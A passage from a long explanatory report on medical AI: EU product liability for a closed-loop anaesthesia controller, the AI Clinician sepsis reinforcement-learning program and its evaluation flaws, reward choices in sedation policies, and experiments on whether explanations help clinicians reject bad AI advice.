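| A defect | The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence it had to disclose |
| A defect | The patient shows that the controller breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury |
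| A defect | The patient shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury |
| A causal link | The controller is defective and the injury is of a kind "typically consistent" with the defect |
| A defect, a causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely |

It would be an obvious malfunction if the pump emptied its whole syringe into the patient in a minute, but not if it delivered an extra 17.5 mg over five minutes. A missing log could help her claim, because a product without a legally required logging function breaks a safety rule.

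The last presumption helps a patient more in countries where the usual standard of proof is higher. If the overdose raised the rate of heart injury from 4 to 9 in 100, the chance that it caused hers is 56%, as calculated earlier. German judges normally have to be convinced, and 56% would not convince them, but it might make the link "likely", a word the directive does not define. In Ireland, a patient only has to show that something is more probable than not, so 56% is already enough and the presumption adds little.

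If the overdose raised the risk of heart injury from 4 in 100 to only 6 in 100, the chance that it caused the patient's injury would be 33%. She could hardly argue that a causal link was likely, but if she had proved the defect, she could still argue that heart injury is typical of a propofol overdose. The manufacturer would reply that two in three of these injuries would have happened anyway. The directive does not settle whether such figures are enough to rebut the presumption of causation.

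Finland and Sweden proposed to drop the word "excessive" from the last presumption, according to Lanphear and colleagues, who doubt that the directive allows it. With that change, a patient in either country might qualify for the presumption if her case was difficult to prove, but not excessively so.

### How opacity can count against the manufacturer

Under ordinary rules of proof, an opaque controller protects its manufacturer, because a patient can't show what was wrong with the machine without finding out how it chose the dose. The new rules partly reverse this. If the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes a defect. If the company discloses everything and an expert still cannot explain the dose, the patient can argue that proof is excessively difficult. The directive's preamble lists machine learning and innovative medical devices as examples of complexity,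 and says the patient does not have to explain how an AI system works to make this argument.

A claim involving the fixed proportional-integral formula would probably not qualify for the presumption, because an expert with the log could recalculate every dose. The claimant would not need the presumption anyway, since the same calculation would show that the false error kept raising the infusion rate after the noise had stopped. If a neural network had set the dose, she would have a stronger case for the presumption. The manufacturer would also find it harder to rebut, because it could show that the network had performed well in thousands of earlier operations but not why it produced this dose for this patient.

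Opacity is not a defect in itself. The patient still has to show that a defect is likely, and an unexplained fall in blood pressure during abdominal surgery would not be enough evidence on its own.

The directive also covers learning machines. Under its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. Matthias thought it unjust to blame manufacturers for such machines' unpredictable behaviour. Liability without fault avoids this objection because it makes the company pay without declaring it blameworthy.

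### A coding error

Suppose the controller's specification requires it to return to the earlier propofol rate after 30 seconds of poor signal, but a programmer typed 300. The noise lasted five minutes, so the safeguard came too late, and the patient received 17.5 mg of extra propofol instead of 1.4 mg.

The patient needs the log to show what the pump did, and the specification and code to show what it should have done. Her expert can then prove the defect directly. Every copy of that software version contains the same error, so later patients should not have to prove it again. Causation is harder to prove because she has to show, with or without a presumption, that the extra drug injured her heart.

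The manufacturer's best defence is that bleeding or the surgery itself caused the injury. The manufacturer can also try the development risk defence, which requires it to prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence should fail because the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what this company knew, and one minute of simulated noise would have exposed the error.

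The directive does not affect negligence claims under national law, so the patient can also sue the hospital and the anaesthetist. Neither could have found a wrong number in the manufacturer's code. The hospital could be liable if it had ignored a recall, and the anaesthetist if she had ignored a poor-signal warning for four minutes. Germany's civil code also presumes a treatment error when a risk that the hospital could fully control injures a patient. That presumption could help the patient if the pump had been badly maintained, but a hidden coding error was not under the hospital's control.

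### A harmful update

Now suppose the controller had a working safeguard in 2027. In 2029 the manufacturer sends an update that is meant to make it respond faster but also removes a filter against electrical noise.

The patient must show which software version was running and that the update made it unsafe. An expert could feed her recorded brain signal into both versions. If the old one gives 1.4 mg of extra propofol and the new one gives 17.5 mg, she has good evidence that the update caused the overdose. A court can make the manufacturer compile existing documents for her, but its power to make the company run this test is less clear. If the manufacturer later restores the filter, that alone does not prove that the version without it was defective.

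A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. This defence fails when the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control, which lasts for as long as it can supply updates. The development risk defence also applies to the whole period of control, so the manufacturer would have to show that nobody could have discovered the problem in 2029, but the need to filter electrical noise was well known long before then.

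If the manufacturer sends a correction within two weeks and the hospital does not install it for three months, a court should probably treat the delay as a third party's contribution to the injury, which does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The preamble protects a manufacturer when the owner does not install a safety update, but that passage concerns dangers left by a lack of updates, and here the manufacturer's own update created the danger. The patient could also sue the hospital in negligence for the delay. The anaesthetist would rarely be at fault, unless she knew about the problem and used the controller anyway.

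### A controller that worked as designed on an unusual patient

In the last variant there is no noise and the code is correct. An uncommon pattern of brain activity keeps this patient's BIS at 60 however much propofol she receives. The target is 50, so the controller calculates a constant error of 10. The proportional term adds 20 µg/kg/min, and the integral term grows by 2 µg/kg/min every minute. After half an hour the rate has risen from 100 to 180 µg/kg/min. She has received an extra 105 mg, six times as much as in the noise case.

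Her main difficulty is proving a defect, since the controller did what its designers intended. The manufacturer will argue that the public cannot expect a machine to suit every brain, and that nobody knew about this pattern when it sold the controller. The development risk defence could succeed if no researcher had described the pattern, but probably not if a journal had published even a few such cases.

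Much depends on how the court describes the defect. The patient should argue that it was the lack of a limit or alarm when the rate kept rising and the BIS did not respond, rather than the failure to recognise a rare brain pattern. Engineers have long known that an integral term keeps growing while an error persists, so the manufacturer could have discovered that problem without knowing about her condition. She should win on this argument if the controller had no such safeguard, but a controller that stopped at a sensible limit and alerted the anaesthetist would be hard to call defective.

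Lanphear and colleagues report that Finland will continue to exclude the development risk defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. A claim that fails in Germany might therefore succeed in Finland.

The anaesthetist is more exposed to a negligence claim here than in the other two variants because she had half an hour, not five minutes, to notice that the rate had gone up by 80% without changing the BIS, perhaps while the blood pressure was falling. The hospital could be liable if it had allowed staff to use the controller on patients whom the manufacturer had excluded. If the controller was not defective and nobody was negligent, both claims fail. The directive allows member states to compensate such patients through separate schemes but does not require it. Sweden, Denmark and Finland already have patient insurance that covers some treatment injuries without proof of fault.

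### Objections and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

German industry groups opposed parts of the new rules. In *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen* (2026), BDI, the national industry federation, welcomed the government's decision not to add stricter rules of its own but criticised the extension to software. It also feared abusive claims and wanted stronger protection for trade secrets. According to DIHK's *Product liability extended*, the chambers of commerce expect more litigation and point to the end of liability ceilings. BVMed (2026), the German medical device association, also lists easier collective lawsuits and outside funding of litigation as risks.

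The fear of more lawsuits is reasonable, since the rules are partly meant to help people who previously could not prove their claims. The objection about trade secrets is weaker, because courts can already restrict access to them. If a company could withhold its dosing formula altogether, the court would often lack the evidence that decides the case.

In *Consumers can claim compensation for harmful products*, the European consumer organisation BEUC counts the new rules among its successes. The main argument for injured people, made in the directive's preamble, is that manufacturers know far more about how a product works than the people it injures do.

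A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped patients with claims for negligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Under the proposal, courts could have ordered companies and professional users to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a patient proved that a hospital had been negligent, for example by ignoring the instructions for an AI controller, the court could also have presumed that this negligence led to the wrong dose. The patient would still have had to prove that the dose caused injury.

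The proposal would have mattered more for closed-loop systems than for decision support, because it was not meant to cover cases where a person acted after considering an AI system's advice. It would probably not have covered the controller in this example, since a fixed formula written by engineers is unlikely to count as AI under EU law.

Members of the European Parliament argued about reviving the withdrawn proposal in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes and should treat AI the same way. The new product liability rules already do this for physical injuries, so her comparison does not show why a second law is necessary. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.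 But the AI Act regulates how companies build and sell their systems and gives an injured patient no right to compensation.

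## The AI Clinician: sepsis treatment learned from old records

The AI Clinician, a research program from Imperial College London, recommends how much fluid and vasopressor to give a patient with sepsis over the next four hours. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The program learned its doses from the records of past patients, whereas engineers wrote the dosing rules of Sedasys and AsisTIVA.

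Doctors disagree about how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor a patient with sepsis needs. Both raise blood pressure, but excess fluid can build up in the body and injure organs, and too much vasopressor can push the pressure high enough to cause bleeding or a stroke. In 2018 Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, looked for better doses using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to the highest total reward. Such programs usually learn by trial and error, but that would be unethical with critically ill patients, so this one learned only from records of past treatment.

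### How the program learned its doses

The researchers used records from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, four-fifths of them for training. They summarised each patient's condition every four hours using 48 variables, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm then grouped similar summaries into 750 states. An action is a combination of doses of the two drugs, each given at one of five levels (none, or one of four ranges), which makes 25 possible actions. The reward comes only at the end of the record, and is +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

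The value of an action in a state, Q(s,a), is the total reward that follows it on average. To value what doctors had actually done, the researchers went through the records and corrected a running estimate at every step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here r is the reward at this step, and s′ and a′ are the patient's next state and next dose. The discount factor γ, 0.99 in the study, makes later rewards count slightly less. The learning rate α sets how far one observation moves the estimate.

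Suppose a dose has an estimated value of 40, and the next patient to receive it moves to a state and dose with an estimated value of 60. With α at 0.1, the new estimate is 40 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.99 × 60 − 40) = 41.9. If another patient then receives the same dose and dies, there is no next state, and the estimate falls to 41.9 + 0.1 × (−100 − 41.9) = 27.7.

To find better doses, the researchers counted how often each dose had led from each state to every other, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. The program used these frequencies to calculate the best dose for each state, assuming the patient would also get the best dose at every later step. The resulting policy is a table with one dose combination for each of the 750 states. Under this policy, patients would have received less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave them. In the hospitals used for testing, patients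 were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have raised that to 30%.

### Judging a policy that nobody has used

The researchers had to estimate how patients would have done under the new policy from the records of patients whose doctors had chosen the treatment. This is called off-policy evaluation. They used importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the policy. At each step, it divides the probability that the policy would choose the dose the patient received by the probability that doctors would choose it, then multiplies these ratios over the whole stay.

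A policy that always picks one dose would give a weight of zero to any patient who ever received a different one. The researchers therefore pretended that theirs would pick its recommended dose 99% of the time and one of the other 24 doses the remaining 1%, or about 0.04% each. Here are two invented patients with two steps each:

| | Patient A, who lived | Patient B, who died |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Recommended dose, which doctors chose 50% of the time: 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98 | The same: 1.98 |
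| Step 2 | Recommended dose, which doctors chose 25% of the time: 0.99 ÷ 0.25 = 3.96 | Another dose, which doctors chose 40% of the time: 0.0004 ÷ 0.4 = 0.001 |
| Weight | 7.84 | 0.002 |

Patient A counts almost 4,000 times as much as patient B, so the weighted average for the two is very nearly +100, although one of them died.

The longer patients stay, the less likely their treatment is to match the policy throughout. If doctors choose the recommended dose 30% of the time, about 1 patient in 37 will match the policy for three steps, but only about 1 in 6 million will match it for thirteen. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured this problem with a similar policy trained on records from the same database. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had any weight in the evaluation. Those 25 had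 stayed for 3.7 steps, compared with an average of 13, so they were not typical. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote the paper, so they knew about the problem.

On a separate database of 79,073 admissions to 128 hospitals, the AI Clinician's policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. Gottesman and colleagues give a rough formula for turning such values into death rates. For stays of 14 steps, 56.9 corresponds to about 17% of patients dying, which is close to the 16.4% who did die in hospital, but 84.5 corresponds to between 1% and 2%. Better doses of two familiar drugs are very unlikely to prevent nine in ten deaths from sepsis, given that the 2018 paper says every new treatment of the previous 10 to 15 years had failed to reduce deaths. It is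 more likely that the method overestimated the policy's value.

The researchers' other evidence was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses had matched the recommendations, and rose as doses went further above or below them. Gottesman and colleagues found a similar U-shaped curve for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Doctors give the largest doses to the sickest patients, who often die, and those doses are far from almost anything a policy recommends. The graph also averaged the differences between given and recommended doses over each stay, so a patient who received a litre more than recommended and then a litre less counted as a perfect match, as the developers later pointed out.

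### The critics and the developers' replies

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in the 2018 paper's results a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. The developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the no-drug score came only from patients who had needed no drugs, and were therefore the healthiest. Their own policy recommends plenty of drugs, so they said it could not have benefited in the same way. This rules out that particular bias but not others, such as a bias towards patients with short stays, and it confirms that a dangerous policy can get a good score.

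Severity of illness also complicates training. Sicker patients receive more treatment and die more often, so treatment can look harmful unless the records capture how sick they were. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the very sickest patients. Almost none of these patients had gone untreated, so the program had no evidence that minimal treatment would be worse than treatments with known poor results. The AI Clinician's developers tried to prevent this by excluding rare transitions and patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment. They report that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of past decisions had matched the recommended dose. In the other 237, nearly a third, doctors had chosen that dose at most 5% of the time. The records also preserve any differences in how doctors treated different groups of patients.

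Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour steps. Vasopressors act almost at once, so a patient's blood pressure can collapse, and then recover after a doctor starts the drug, within one step. The summary of that step may show a normal pressure and a vasopressor, and the program could learn to give vasopressors to people who don't need them. The developers agreed that four hours was coarse and called it a first compromise with the available data.

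The grouping into states is also unstable. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same records into 100 groups several times, changing only the random starting point, and the resulting policies agreed with the first one on 26% of treatment choices. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare* found that a more complex sepsis program was similarly sensitive to its inputs, time steps, reward and random seed. If a different random seed would have produced a different dose, it is hard to claim that either dose is the one the evidence supports.

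The reward depends only on survival. Jeter and colleagues wanted it to include short-term goals such as adequate blood pressure. The developers replied that treatments that improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels have sometimes made long-term survival worse, and that survival is what matters to patients. They are right about the short-term measures. But the reward is +100 whether a patient recovers completely or survives with permanent kidney failure, and many patients would not consider those outcomes equal.

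Finally, Jeter and colleagues published a chart of one patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while their version of the program recommended no treatment. This is weak evidence against the AI Clinician. They had trained their own model on 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs, and the developers were entitled to reject a single chosen example from a different model. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, a team that included several of the developers, later ran a more useful test. They defined four hazardous decisions and counted how often doctors had made them:

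| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Doctors' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| Mean blood pressure above 95 mmHg | Maximum vasopressor | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins, a sign of too little fluid | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

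Across 984,269 data points, the original AI Clinician made 20,079 hazardous decisions and the doctors made 21,489. The team retrained the program with 30 points subtracted from the reward for each hazardous decision, which reduced its number to 18,929.

This is only 12% below the doctors' figure. A penalty makes the program less likely to recommend a hazardous dose, but it will still do so if the estimated benefit is large enough, whereas a fixed limit like those in Sedasys would block the dose. The doctors themselves left very low blood pressure more or less untreated over half the time, and Festor and colleagues suggest that many of those patients were otherwise fairly well. If so, the definition of a hazard is too crude, or the records omit the doctors' reasons.

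The same study estimated the value of the original policy at 99.5 and that of the doctors' treatment at 0. If survival and death still scored +100 and −100, these figures would mean that almost no patients die under the policy and about half die under the doctors. But only 19% of the Boston patients in the 2018 study had died within 90 days.

### Prospective tests and later programs

The developers always said the AI Clinician needed testing on current patients before anyone used it. An NHS ethics committee gave a favourable opinion on the first such study in January 2022, according to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*. The program ran in "shadow mode", in which off-duty doctors saw its recommendations but the treating doctors did not. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* gives a planned enrolment of 15.

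ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the second study, which was to run the program in real time at the bedside in four London intensive care units, with 64 participants. The entry still lists the study as "not yet enrolling", although it was due to finish in June 2023. The outcome measures, given in MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study*, are doctors' opinions, such as whether a dose seems too high and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give it. Neither study appears to have any published results, and neither could have shown whether the program saves lives. That would take a large randomised trial, which the developers planned as the next stage.

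Researchers have meanwhile applied the method to narrower questions. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, used records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals to learn when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, to noradrenaline. The model would have recommended it for 87% of patients, according to a summary by Lesnick, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment matched the model's recommendation.

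This effect is much more believable than the AI Clinician's, but unrecorded differences between patients could still explain it. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians that uses this study as its example, describes the E-value, a measure of that risk. An odds ratio of 0.81 for a common outcome gives an E-value of about 1.46, which means that an unrecorded factor could account for the whole result if it were linked to both the treatment and death by a risk ratio of 1.46. A doctor's impression of how ill someone looks could plausibly be linked to both that strongly.

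A single decision of this kind is easier to test because researchers can turn it into a rule and randomise hospitals to follow it. The VASSPR trial is taking a similar approach, though it tests simple thresholds rather than a learned policy. It will compare deaths at 28 days when clinicians add vasopressin at a noradrenaline dose of 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min, according to its *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial.

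*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) found that the wider field still relies mostly on old records. *medR* (2026) keeps the grid of 25 doses but uses hourly steps. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* extends the approach to patients under anaesthesia and reports that kidney injury was least common when the doses given matched the model's, but this kind of evidence also favoured random dosing. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) uses a simulated sepsis task built from the Boston records and states that scores on it "are not clinical evidence".

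### Two rewards for the same sedation program

A study of sedation and pain relief from January 2026 shows how much depends on the reward. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, used records of 47,144 intensive-care stays to train two policies that set hourly doses of opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine (another sedative). Both policies had the same design and the same data. Each lost reward in proportion to the patient's average reported pain:

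total reward = −w₁ × (average pain ÷ maximum pain) − w₂ × (1 if the patient died, otherwise 0)

The first policy had w₂ set to zero, so deaths, which the study counted up to 30 days after discharge, did not lower its reward. The second had w₂ set to ten times w₁. If w₁ is 1, a patient who dies with an average pain of 2 out of 10 scores −0.2 under the first reward, and a patient who lives with an average of 4 scores −0.4, so the death counts as the better result. Under the second reward, they score −10.2 and −0.4.

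In the test records, patients whose actual doses were closer to either policy reported less pain. Mortality was higher among patients whose doses were closer to the pain-only policy (a rank correlation of 0.119) and lower among those whose doses were closer to the other policy (−0.316). The policies differed most for patients with many other illnesses, for whom the pain-only policy tended towards more opioid and less propofol, and the other policy towards less opioid and more propofol.

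No patient was treated under either policy, so the study cannot show that the pain-only policy would kill people. Doctors often give opioids generously to people who are already dying, and a program rewarded only for low pain scores would learn to imitate that care. The second policy's result also follows partly from its reward, since a program that loses reward for deaths will learn to imitate the treatment survivors received, whether or not it helped them survive. Romero-Hernández and Camara call their findings preliminary and the effects modest, but changing only the reward reversed the association with death. Earlier sedation programs, which they say left survival out of the reward, may therefore have a hazard that the programs' published scores would not reveal.

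### What could explain a recommended dose

For a proportional-integral controller, the formula and the readings are a complete explanation of the dose. The AI Clinician's final policy is even simpler in form, since anyone can look up a state in the table and read off the dose. The developers also published their code. But the entry in the table comes from thousands of patients' records, and looking it up does not tell a doctor whether it is a good dose. She could ask for four kinds of information, shown here for an invented patient:

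| Information | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| State | Group 412, with a typical mean pressure of 61 mmHg and a high lactate | How this patient differs from the rest of the group |
| Similar past patients | Of 180 patients in this state, 8 received the recommended dose and 6 of them lived | Why doctors chose it for those 8 |
| Predicted outcome | A value of 58, against 49 for the usual dose | How uncertain both figures are |
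| Objective | Survival to 90 days | Whether this patient would want something else |

The number of similar patients would probably help the clinician most at the bedside, because she could see when a confident-looking recommendation depends on only eight people. Seeing the patient's state as the program recorded it would let her spot missing information. Habli and colleagues describe a patient who is visibly waterlogged while the program, which has no record of some fluid losses, recommends more fluid. The program's objective matters most when the hospital is deciding whether to buy the program.

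The 2018 paper did not explain the AI Clinician's recommendations for individual patients. The developers trained separate random forest models to predict from patient data whether doctors had given a drug and whether the AI Clinician would recommend it, then ranked the variables by importance. They concluded that the program's decisions were "clinically interpretable". Jeter and colleagues objected that such a ranking does not explain why a particular patient should get a particular dose, and the developers conceded this. The random forests also ignored dose size, which is most of what a doctor would want explained.

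*Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses two newer explanation methods. The first, attention weights, shows how heavily a neural network weighted each input, though a heavily weighted input may have little effect on the final dose. The second has a language model write a rationale from the patient's vital signs, retrieved medical knowledge and the recommended dose. This explanation is post-hoc, since the language model had no part in choosing the dose and may be able to justify a different one just as fluently. A simple check would be to give the language model deliberately wrong doses and count how often its rationale supports them.

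*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) presented the AI Clinician's recommendations alongside the course of the patient's illness, and doctors' reactions varied.

Another approach is to test how the policy behaves. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) changes a patient's data in controlled ways and checks the response. Irrelevant noise should not alter the dose, a fall in blood pressure should not reduce support, and more severe shock should bring a stronger response. The aim is to find policies that have learned to withdraw treatment when guidelines call for more. According to the American Medical Informatics Association conference abstract, one source of this error is records of patients moving to comfort care, and standard performance measures do not detect the error. Such tests work on opaque systems and could catch serious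 errors before anyone uses the program. However, they find only the faults that somebody thought to test for, and they rely on guidelines being correct, although the program is meant to improve on those guidelines.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* calls the resulting problem the "mysterious oracle dilemma". If a program gives better advice than doctors on average but is sometimes wrong, its best and worst recommendations may both look strange. An explanation is useful to the extent that it helps a doctor tell them apart.

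### Who chose the reward

The AI Clinician's developers based the reward only on survival at 90 days. Festor and colleagues chose the four hazards from expert opinion and the literature, and set the 30-point penalty by trial and error until it changed the policy. Romero-Hernández and Camara required death to count for more than pain, but they treated the exact ratio as a technical setting and chose it to keep the networks' prediction errors small. How much risk of death to accept for less pain is a moral question that cannot be settled by measuring prediction errors. Gottesman and colleagues say that clinicians should help choose the reward. Patients and families have at least as strong a claim, since some would accept a higher risk of dying for less pain.

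Habli and colleagues use the AI Clinician to examine who is accountable. The doctor appears to have control because she makes the final decision, but she can't control how the program interprets the data. She can either work out her own answer first, in which case the program adds little, or accept its advice without knowing the reasons. This is part of their argument for holding developers accountable too.

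A doctor can answer for whether a dose suited the patient in front of her, for example if she gave more fluid to someone who was visibly waterlogged. She can't answer for a trade-off between pain and survival that was built into the program's reward and never disclosed to her. The developers answer for that trade-off, because they chose it and could have tested other choices and published the results. A hospital shares their responsibility if it read what the program maximises before adopting it, and is at fault if it never asked.

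## Experiments on whether explanations help doctors reject bad advice

Wrong advice from a machine can mislead even experienced doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Explanations are meant to help, because a doctor who sees the machine's reasons might recognise a bad one.

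### Four effects that can come apart

An explanation might make doctors trust a program more, agree with it more often, make better decisions overall or catch more of its errors. Only catching more errors makes them better supervisors of the program, but researchers often measure the other effects. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, note that most papers concentrate on understanding, trust and performance.

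In an invented example, a program gives correct advice for 90 of 100 patients. Doctors make the right decision only when they accept correct advice or reject incorrect advice. Adding explanations raises their acceptance rate from 70% to 90% for both correct and incorrect advice.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Right decisions | 66 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
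| Wrong advice rejected | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Decisions improve even though the doctors catch fewer errors, because the program is usually right. If it were right for only 30 patients in 100, the same rise in acceptance would cut the number of correct decisions from 42 to 34.

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* found that explanations were associated with greater trust in all three studies that used tabular data, though two of them warned of too much or too little trust. Ideally, explanations would raise trust in good systems and lower it in poor ones. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that they often did, but that they occasionally made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

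### Intensive-care doctors prescribing for sepsis

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients described on a computer screen. After four practice cases, each doctor had twelve test cases spread over four conditions. One condition showed only the patient's data, and each of the others added the doses that doctors had given similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or that recommendation with an explanation.

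The recommendation alone shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour from those of doctors who saw only the data. With the explanation, the shift was 85 ml an hour. Vasopressor doses shifted by 0.05 µg/kg/min with or without the explanation. The doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and their ratings did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice.

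These results measure only influence on doctors, because nobody knows the right dose for such patients and the researchers counted a shift in either direction. The explanation was also weak. It listed the five variables on which the patient was closest to his group's average, which helps to show why the program put him in that group but not why the dose would suit him. Some doctors said the variables made no physiological sense.

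A later experiment, reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, did distinguish good advice from bad. In a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse, 38 doctors treated six patients each. They chose doses, then saw advice the researchers had invented, along with four kinds of explanation. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The doctors then said whether they would stop the machine if it were about to give the dose automatically, a decision close to the one an anaesthetist faces when supervising a closed-loop system.

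The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% given for unsafe doses in the paper's abstract includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion. The nurse then argued in favour of the machine's advice on one unsafe dose per doctor, and two junior doctors who had meant to stop the dose changed their minds.

An 83% success rate is encouraging, but the unsafe doses were extreme and the doctors could take as long as they liked. Every doctor also saw explanations, so the rate cannot show whether the explanations helped. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) gives limited evidence from 19 of the doctors, whose eyes settled on the AI screen 962 times on average when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Most of the extra looks went to the recommendation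 itself. The averages for the explanations were 94 and 75, a difference that could be due to chance, though with so few doctors the study could easily have missed a real one.

### A biased model with a heatmap

The best-known trial from this period compared advice with and without explanations. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and asked them to judge from written cases whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' acute respiratory failure. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes how the team trained some of the models to make systematic errors, such as giving a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

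Half the participants also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced the model. For the model biased by age, the heatmap highlighted low bone density, which is unrelated to pneumonia, so it should have alerted participants to the fault.

| | Change in accuracy from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
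| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmap recovered about 2 of the 11 lost points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A moderate benefit is therefore possible, but the trial does not support the idea that a heatmap makes a biased model safe. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, and the clinician has to work out why. A clinician who sees colour over the ribs may assume that the model is responding to something in the lung behind them.

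### Language models that give reasons

Language models can write out an argument in ordinary prose, which a doctor might find easier to check than a heatmap. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. A control group had no help. The others received advice from GPT-4, by now an old model, in one of three formats:

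| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over control | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the full reasoning as with almost none. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, which is true in comparison with the ranked list, because radiologists followed the list even when its first choice was wrong. When the model was right, radiologists agreed with it more often if they saw the reasoning, but they followed the diagnosis slightly more often when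 the reasoning contained mistakes (94.0%) than when it did not (90.8%). Perhaps they already knew the answer and did not need to read closely.

GPT-4 was also right in one more case out of 20 when it wrote out its reasoning. Since radiologists followed correct diagnoses about 90% of the time, that one case could explain up to 4.5 percentage points of reasoning's 7.2-point advantage over the plain diagnosis. Reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for the model's accuracy. But the researchers found no significant effect when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format.

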